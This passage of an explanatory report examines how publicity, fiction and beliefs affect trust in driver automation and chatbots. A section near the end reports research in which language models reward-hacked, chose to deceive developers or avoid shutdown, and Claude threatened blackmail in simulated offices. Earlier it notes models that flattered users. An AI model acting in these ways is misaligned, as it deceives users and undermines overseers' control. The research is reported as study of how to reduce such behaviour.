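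These reports don't include the number of miles driven, so they can't be used to calculate how often the system fails. They also don't show how much trust contributed to the crashes. When a car runs a red light, the system has made an error, and the driver's trust matters only if a more watchful person would have braked in time. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the agency was also considering a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, of which there were about 1,000.

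### Who is to blame?

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much.

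According to Kuai Keji's *Tesla ordered to pay $240 million over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the car site Electrek, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash in an August 2025 verdict. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation from the company and $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, arguing that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, that he had accepted responsibility from the start, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The jury evidently gave this argument some weight, since it assigned McGee most of the responsibility, but it also found Tesla partly responsible.

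The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. That July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to cancel the award or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million. They said excessive damages would hold back useful inventions.

Tesla has settled most similar cases before they reached a jury. In September 2026 it settled one over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine, killing the Tesla's driver. According to ITHome's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 2023 Autopilot crash* (2026), the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Because this ruling came before any trial, it did not establish that the name caused the crash. The settlement terms are secret.

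The defence that the driver pressed the accelerator is sometimes correct. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

Tesla also argues that Autopilot makes driving safer. It has reported one crash every six or seven million miles with the system on, compared with about one every 700,000 miles for American drivers in general. The comparison is unfair because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and because Teslas are newer than the average car.

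In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", which put the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state at risk. Tesla replied that it had always told customers to supervise the car, and that the state had known about the names for years without objecting. In December 2025 an administrative judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed suspending the licences for 30 days. The DMV instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla complained that no customer had reported a problem, and went to court to have the finding reversed.

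Buyers have also sued Tesla, which argues that they cannot sue as a group because there is no proof that they all saw the disputed claim on its website (Law360, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). The objection is reasonable, both legally and as a point about what causes crashes. The IIHS survey shows that a system's name can change what people believe about it, and the Munich experiment shows that beliefs can change where drivers look, but no study has measured how many crashes on real roads a name has caused.

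### Warnings that people switch off

Undertrust is harder to see than overtrust, because crashes that could have been prevented by heeding a warning aren't reported as such. Some people refuse to ride in a safer car, but undertrust is also common among people who already own the machine. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, that operators often underuse automated aids as well as rely on them too much.

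Parasuraman and Riley blame false alarms for much of this disuse. Suppose a collision warning sounds for a real danger once every 10,000 miles and falsely once every 100 miles. Only one alarm in 101 is real, so a driver who learns to ignore the sound will be right 99% of the time but will also ignore the real warning. The driver's low trust in each alarm is well calibrated, so the problem is how the alarm is set.

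In 1997, a Korean Air jet flew into a hill on its approach to the airport on Guam, and 228 people died. A radar system on the ground could have warned controllers that the plane was too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted it because of its frequent false alarms. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's errors and named the restriction as a contributing cause.

In cars, the best evidence concerns systems that warn drivers or steer them back when they drift out of their lane. For a 2017 study, IIHS researchers checked nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. The lane systems were on in only 51% of the cars that had them, while systems that warn of a crash ahead or brake to prevent one were on in 93%. Owners who had the lane systems off gave up a real benefit, since IIHS has estimated that lane warnings reduce the crashes they target by 11%, and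 those that cause injury by 21%.

When IIHS repeated the check in 2024, about 87% of cars had their lane systems on. Newer systems tend to beep less and steer more gently, so the change may be due more to better design than to drivers having a better opinion of automation.

Too little trust in robots could be just as dangerous in a real fire. In Wagner's virtual emergency, only 27% of people followed robots that pointed the way, although the robots had made no mistakes and no crowd contradicted them. If fire had blocked the familiar exit, the other 73% would have been walking towards it.

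## How do stories and publicity affect the safe use of chatbots?

The expectations users form from stories and publicity can change how a chatbot behaves, because its replies depend on what they type. These expectations can also affect how far users trust it.

### What people hear before a conversation

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested whether people's beliefs about a mental-health support chatbot affect how much they trust it. They randomly divided 310 people into three groups and told one that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it would try to deceive them, and the third that it had no motives. Everyone then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour. Half of each group used one built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and the other half used a version of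 ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who were told that a chatbot cared believed what they were told, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The people told that it cared also rated its advice higher.

The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly. A language model continues a text in keeping with what came before, so warm messages produced warm replies, which gave users more reason to think it cared. Suspicious users' messages reinforced their suspicion in the same way, and the difference in tone grew as the conversation went on. The descriptions had more effect with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, probably because ELIZA's rules adapt less to a user's tone.

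The random assignment makes this good evidence that a short description can change how people treat a chatbot. Some of the published comparisons are weaker evidence because they are between people who came to see the chatbot as caring and people who did not, and a pleasant conversation may persuade someone that the chatbot cares.

The way an AI is described doesn't always change how people see it. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports an attempt to make one group see an AI as having a mind and another see it as lacking one. When 46 participants described the AI in their own words, the two groups' descriptions were much the same.

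Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether first impressions of a language model last once people use it. They gave each of 162 Americans one of six models, along with a page that described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering page rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one (*d* = 0.66). After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the work depended on the actual model, not on the description.

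In one experiment on inventing funny acronyms, people who thought they had a better model submitted text about twice as close to the model's own wording. Copying a joke is harmless, but doing the same with a legal document or a dose of medicine could be dangerous.

### Help from an AI that isn't there

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient. Several researchers have applied the idea to AI by telling people that an AI is helping them when it is doing nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed that an AI was watching them through a webcam and choosing suitable word puzzles thought they had done better, but their error rate was no lower than that of other participants.

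von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, found much the same with an ordinary computer mouse. Their 28 participants, all students, expected to do better when they believed that AI was correcting the mouse's movements, but were no faster or more accurate, and did not find the task easier. An experiment this small would probably miss a small benefit.

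People may also ignore bad reports about an AI. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told 31 people that an AI would make them better at recognising letters that flashed on a screen, and told 33 others that it would make them worse and more stressed. Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on, and both did slightly better, though there was no AI. In an online repeat with 95 people, the discouraging description again did not lower expectations.

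The placebo experiments suggest that belief in AI raises confidence more reliably than performance. People who wrongly believe AI is helping them may check their work less, though none of the three experiments measured checking. These results seem to conflict with the finding that the words "artificial intelligence" put shoppers off a television, but the shoppers were considering spending money, while the people in the placebo experiments risked nothing.

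### Invented court cases

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them, Steven Schwartz, told the judge he had believed that the program "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. He was misled both by what he already believed about the program and by its confident reply.

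Courts have since dealt with many more such cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, nine in ten of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third.

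Charlotin's database leaves out inventions that no court noticed, since it records only decisions that deal with the problem. The fall may also hide a change in the kind of mistake. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI can produce arguments that hurt the client and are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

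Publicity about the 2023 case did not stop the problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled expecting the story to spread widely and "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. The publicity may have stopped some of them, but AI use was growing quickly at the same time, which could have hidden the effect. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Most of the people in the database were also representing themselves, and they are less likely than lawyers to have read about the case.

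Advertising may have encouraged some professionals to rely on AI. Sellers of specialised legal research programs promised to avoid invented citations, and one advertised its citations as "hallucination-free". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such programs "hallucinated" in 17% to 33% of their answers. The article counted false or wrongly sourced statements as well as invented cases.

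No study has separated the effect of publicity from the effect of how chatbots present their answers. An invented citation has a plausible name, a court and a page number, so it could fool someone who had read nothing about AI. Charlotin attributes most of the recent fall to better models, which suggests that the product matters more than its reputation.

### Medical advice, followed and refused

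Nobody keeps a similar count of people harmed by a chatbot's medical advice, so the evidence consists of single cases and experiments. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a man of 60 who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and arrived at hospital with hallucinations and paranoia from bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversations, but when they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it mentioned bromide without a specific health warning. Their report doesn't include what he had read or heard about AI beforehand.

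An experiment by Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of how a chatbot writes. They showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from a language model, without saying which were which. People trusted the model's inaccurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were often willing to follow them. Beliefs about AI can't explain this, because the participants didn't know which answers came from AI, so the fluent writing was enough to gain their trust.

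When people are told that advice comes from AI, they tend to trust it less. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. People who thought AI was involved found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. This is undertrust, since the advice was the same. AI's reputation may therefore make people more cautious about its medical advice, although the way it writes makes them less cautious.

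Good advice from a chatbot helps only if the user acts on it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used any source they liked. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and others did not include the chatbot's correct suggestion in their answer.

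Doctors can also fail to benefit from chatbots. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have dismissed its suggestions because they came from a machine, but GPT-4 alone also had careful instructions written by the researchers, which the doctors did not have.

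### Delusions, dependence and belief in a conscious machine

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. That November, lawyers filed seven more cases against the company, four over suicides and three over delusions or other breakdowns. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks of Canada, spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT over three weeks and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. These are allegations, and a court has to decide what caused each death or breakdown.

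Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco treated a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. In Denmark, psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots appeared to have harmed them, for example by worsening delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so there were probably more cases.

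OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, because many people have these illnesses anyway, and someone who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot for company.

There is good evidence that agreeable chatbots can do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models approved of users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace, but trusted the chatbot more. The experiments covered everyday quarrels, so they support the allegations about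 delusions only indirectly.

Companies also use fiction to present their chatbots. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's speaking voice in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film in which a man falls in love with his operating system. Before his suicide in 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer confided in a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Its maker, Character.AI, agreed in January 2026 to settle his mother's lawsuit. Altman's post may have led some people to expect a companion, and the character may have made the chatbot more absorbing, but no study separates these influences from the effect of a chatbot that is always available and usually agrees with the user.

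Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious may find it harder to doubt what it says or to stop using it. How many people think so depends on the question. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and 67% gave it more than the lowest possible score. In a survey that year by the Sentience Institute, an American non-profit, about one in five adults said that some AI was already sentient, and one in ten said that ChatGPT was. Many people evidently think a chatbot might be conscious without believing that it is.

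A chatbot's manner can strengthen people's belief that AI is conscious. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), repeated conversations with an AI that sought a relationship raised people's impression that AI is conscious by 11 percentage points, and their belief that it really is by 4.9 points. Most people still did not believe AI is conscious, and a single session had no clear effect on the belief. Human-like wording in news articles also made little difference in one sitting, so chatbots may have more influence than the press because people spend more time with them.

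### Stories that models learn from

Stories about AI may also affect safety through the text used to train chatbots, even if they persuade no reader. Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they teach it to give the kinds of answers they want. If the pretraining text contains many stories about machines that deceive their makers, a model in the role of an AI may act deceptively because it predicts that as the most likely continuation. The researcher Alex Turner set out this hypothesis in a 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*.

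In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents about whether Claude cheats, that is, gets a high score without doing what the user wanted. The documents described cheating but gave no examples to copy. In the largest model, documents saying that Claude cheats raised the rate of cheating from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents saying that it does not cheat lowered the rate to 3.5%. Realistic post-training removed the worst behaviour and left only weak effects on the rest.

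In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small model from scratch, changing only the training text about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one harmful, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios resembled documents the researchers had added to the training text, and others came from textbooks they had kept out of those documents.

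| Text used in training | Harmful choices, scenarios like the added documents | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had far more effect than bad ones, which made no difference to the textbook scenarios. After post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the hypothesis well, although bad examples added late in training had a more lasting effect. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in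 the world. The text they removed included news and research as well as fiction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of novels and films from that of other text.

The idea that stories about AI can affect how chatbots behave reached the public in May 2026, when Anthropic explained why earlier versions of Claude had threatened blackmail in simulated offices. Euronews (2026) reported that the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful, saying that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. Training on stories about admirable AI and documents on the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

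That result shows that good stories can help, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem. Training on examples of Claude giving people thoughtful advice on ethical dilemmas worked even better. It cut a combined measure of harmful behaviour from 22% to about 1%, although the examples contained no stories about AI. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the internet, because its own training had left the gap, though Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge the gap openly. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

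Some people now argue that writers should stop describing dangerous AI. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, disagrees, arguing that post-training shapes a model much more than pretraining does and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". The project has an interest in the question, because it published a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe, but the amount of text used in experiments supports its point about single stories. Tice and colleagues added the equivalent of about 40,000 novels to each model's training data. Companies can also change the mix of training data themselves, without asking anyone to keep quiet. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, though it lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

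## What brings people's views closer to what the machines can do?

A good remedy for mistaken beliefs about AI and robots makes those beliefs more accurate, whether people end up liking the machines more or less. For example, someone who trusts a car's automation too much needs to trust it less.

People who promote AI often treat an accurate opinion and a favourable one as the same thing. Many assume that people fear technology because they don't understand it, and that teaching them will win them over. Social scientists call this the deficit model. On the web page for *AI narratives*, its project on stories about AI, the Royal Society calls for a "well-founded" public dialogue as key to continued public confidence, though an honest discussion of a bad system should reduce confidence in it. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew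 more science were only slightly more favourable to it. Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who knew more about AI were less keen to use it.

It is also easier to measure how much people trust a program than whether they trust it at the right times. Suppose a program answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the rest. Another accepts 80 answers at random, about 64 of them right. Both accept answers equally often, but only the first can tell the right ones from the wrong ones. To see this difference, a researcher has to check each decision against whether the program's answer was right, and many studies of remedies don't.

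### Using the machine and seeing it fail

Riding in a self-driving car usually raises trust. In a 2018 field experiment by Zhigang Xu and colleagues, 300 Chinese students trusted such a car more after a ride. Christian Gold and colleagues (2015) also found that trust rose among 72 people in a driving simulator, although the simulated car handed control back to them during the drive. Neither result shows whether the new level of trust was justified, since a short ride is unlikely to include a rare failure.

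Longer experience can make people careless. IIHS and MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month, and ten of the cars had a system that kept them centred in their lane. By the end, drivers using that system were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start. The group was small, but cameras recorded what the drivers did, which is better evidence than a questionnaire.

People can also misjudge a tool they use every day. In 2025 the research organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards thought it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers can still misjudge the effect because they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

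Experience corrects beliefs better when failures are frequent and obvious, as in the Chemnitz experiment on cruise control. Trainers can deliberately show people such failures. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Students who saw the program make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not thoroughly enough. The experiment measured checking directly, so it is good evidence that the training changed behaviour, but it was small and covered one kind of task.

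### Showing how sure the machine is

A car or chatbot can also display its confidence while someone is using it. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 Swedish drivers travel through simulated snow in a self-driving car. Drivers who saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope trusted it less than the others did and took over faster when needed, yet they also spent more time looking away from the road. They apparently knew better when it was safe to look away, which an average trust score would not have shown.

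Expressions of doubt in an AI's answers can help too. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from an invented AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Vaguer wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that might have been due to chance. People still followed some wrong answers.

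Better calibrated trust doesn't always improve the result. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) asked people to guess strangers' incomes with help from a program that displayed its confidence. Participants followed the program more when its confidence was high, as they should have, but their final guesses were no more accurate, because people tended to be wrong in the same cases as the program. Such displays also work only if the stated confidence is accurate. The New York lawyer, for example, got a false assurance from ChatGPT that an invented case was real.

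### Warnings and lessons

A short warning can make people harder for an AI to persuade. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans talked to a language model instructed to change their political views. A brief warning that such models can argue selectively cut the change in their beliefs by 48% and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. But the warning makes people's beliefs more accurate only when the AI's arguments are misleading, and someone who discounts a true argument because of it ends up worse informed.

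Longer lessons have had mixed results. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, describes work by Chiang and Yin in which people who learned about machine learning relied on a program when it performed well and were cautious when its results were doubtful. The review also cites a study in which general digital skills raised trust in medical AI while knowledge of AI lowered it.

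Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave some final-year school pupils a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had everyone solve maths puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. Pupils accepted the wrong suggestions 52% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make pupils ignore more of the correct suggestions. In contrast, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

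Lessons on using AI effectively can make people more likely to trust it too much. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. About 84% of consultants working without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and a short course on using it.

People's own reports of what they have learned are weak evidence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played a game as a language model being trained rated their own knowledge of AI higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Trust fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, possibly because both had read about AI's limitations. Without the control group, the fall would have looked like an effect of the game.

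### Rules for sellers

Regulators can also act against companies that make false claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, started a campaign against deceptive AI claims in September 2024. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had to pay $193,000 and tell its subscribers about the case. The FTC also banned it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. Workado said its program could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that the program was 53% accurate in tests on ordinary text, about as good as tossing a coin. The company must now keep evidence for such claims and email its customers about the settlement.

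Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen cases in 2025, while the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three between April 2025 and the following February. The periods differ, and the definitions probably do too. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly because the agency thought the order burdened innovation.

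Since January 2023, California has barred sellers from naming or describing a driver-assistance system in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car drives itself. Sellers must also give each buyer a notice explaining what the system can and can't do, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*. The California DMV had already begun its case against Tesla by then, so the law can't be the only reason Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) quotes another claim covered by the case, that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

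Renaming a product can leave the other claims in its advertising unchanged. After Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. But Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the German web page still claims the system is seven times safer than human drivers.

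Private lawsuits have done less. In October 2026 an appeals court stopped Californian buyers from suing Tesla as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

These rules have removed some false claims, but no study has measured whether customers understand the products better as a result. The IIHS experiment on names gives some reason to expect that they do.

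### Other stories, pictures and words

The Royal Society's 2018 review recommended a wider range of storytellers and more public discussion of AI. Nobody has tested whether a wider range of storytellers makes the public's beliefs more accurate. Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered a message, but the review argued that different people would tell different stories.

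In 2019 two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days hearing evidence on whether it matters more for an AI system to be accurate or to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy in health care but put more weight on explanations in recruitment and criminal justice, which suggests that jurors could judge each use separately. The juries had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the discussion changed jurors' views.

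The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on wording, tested messages about AI between July 2022 and March 2023 for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It randomly assigned 7,867 American adults from an opt-in panel to read a short message or nothing. Explaining how people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4% to 6%. Comparing AI to an echo of society's biases raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 6.5% when the message also mentioned powerful people's interests. Without that mention, the increase was only 1.75%, which may be due to chance.

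These effects are small, and participants answered right after reading. Each message had only about 225 readers. The second round alone compared twelve messages with the control group on five sets of questions, and about three of those sixty comparisons would appear "significant" by chance. Most of the testing took place before the public had much experience of chatbots.

Many message tests don't measure accuracy. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes how a consultancy replaced one argument for AI safety with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing" because the new claim scored better with listeners.

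Better Images of AI, a British-led project, offers news editors free pictures to replace glowing brains and white plastic robots. There is no good evidence that its pictures change readers' beliefs, and pictures alone had no effect in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment. Editors may still prefer illustrations that aren't misleading.

Journalists have also been given advice on covering AI. In 2022 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton published a list of eighteen common faults in AI reporting, such as repeating companies' publicity and describing programs as if they were people. In 2023 the Associated Press told its reporters to avoid human-like descriptions of AI and to beware of developers' far-fetched claims. Hou and colleagues' experiment suggests that changing human-like wording makes little difference to readers. Checking companies' claims seems more promising because it changes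 the facts readers get, but nobody has tested how it affects them.

### Does the public need correcting?

A campaign to correct the public assumes that the experts are right. The sociologist Brian Wynne described a case where they were wrong. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, British officials told sheep farmers in Cumbria that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. The scientists had relied on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, and the farmers' hills were peaty.

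AI experts are much more optimistic than the public. TechCrunch's *Stanford report highlights growing disconnect between AI insiders and everyone else* cites several of the figures below, which come from 2024 Pew surveys.

| Expect a positive effect over twenty years on | AI experts | American public |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 56% | 17% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
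| Medical care | 84% | 44% |

TechCrunch compares the experts' 56% with the 10% of Americans who are more excited than concerned, which exaggerates the gap because the two figures come from different questions. The gap is still large, but it doesn't prove that the public is ignorant. Pew drew its experts from speakers and authors at AI conferences, who have chosen to work on the technology and often profit from it. They know more than most people about software, but a call-centre worker may know more about what an employer will do with it. The two groups largely agreed on regulation, with more than half of each fearing that the government would do too little.

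The FrameWorks Institute's advice is an example of how correction can go wrong. The institute treats the idea of AI as an existential threat as a misconception, and reports that some people who feared a takeover seemed reassured after reading that AI isn't conscious. But Bostrom's argument about superintelligence requires only a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal, not a conscious one, so the message doesn't address the reason for the fear. Many experts share that fear. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

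Defenders of public education reply that anyone can check many beliefs about AI. Chatbots do invent court cases, and drivers using Autopilot do have to watch the road. People who don't know this can get hurt, so respect for their opinions is a poor reason to leave them uninformed. This is a strong argument for teaching people what a product does today. It is much weaker for predictions about society, and it does not apply to value judgements, such as whether cheaper services are worth the loss of jobs.

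Experts also change their minds quickly. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they gave the same odds for 2047.
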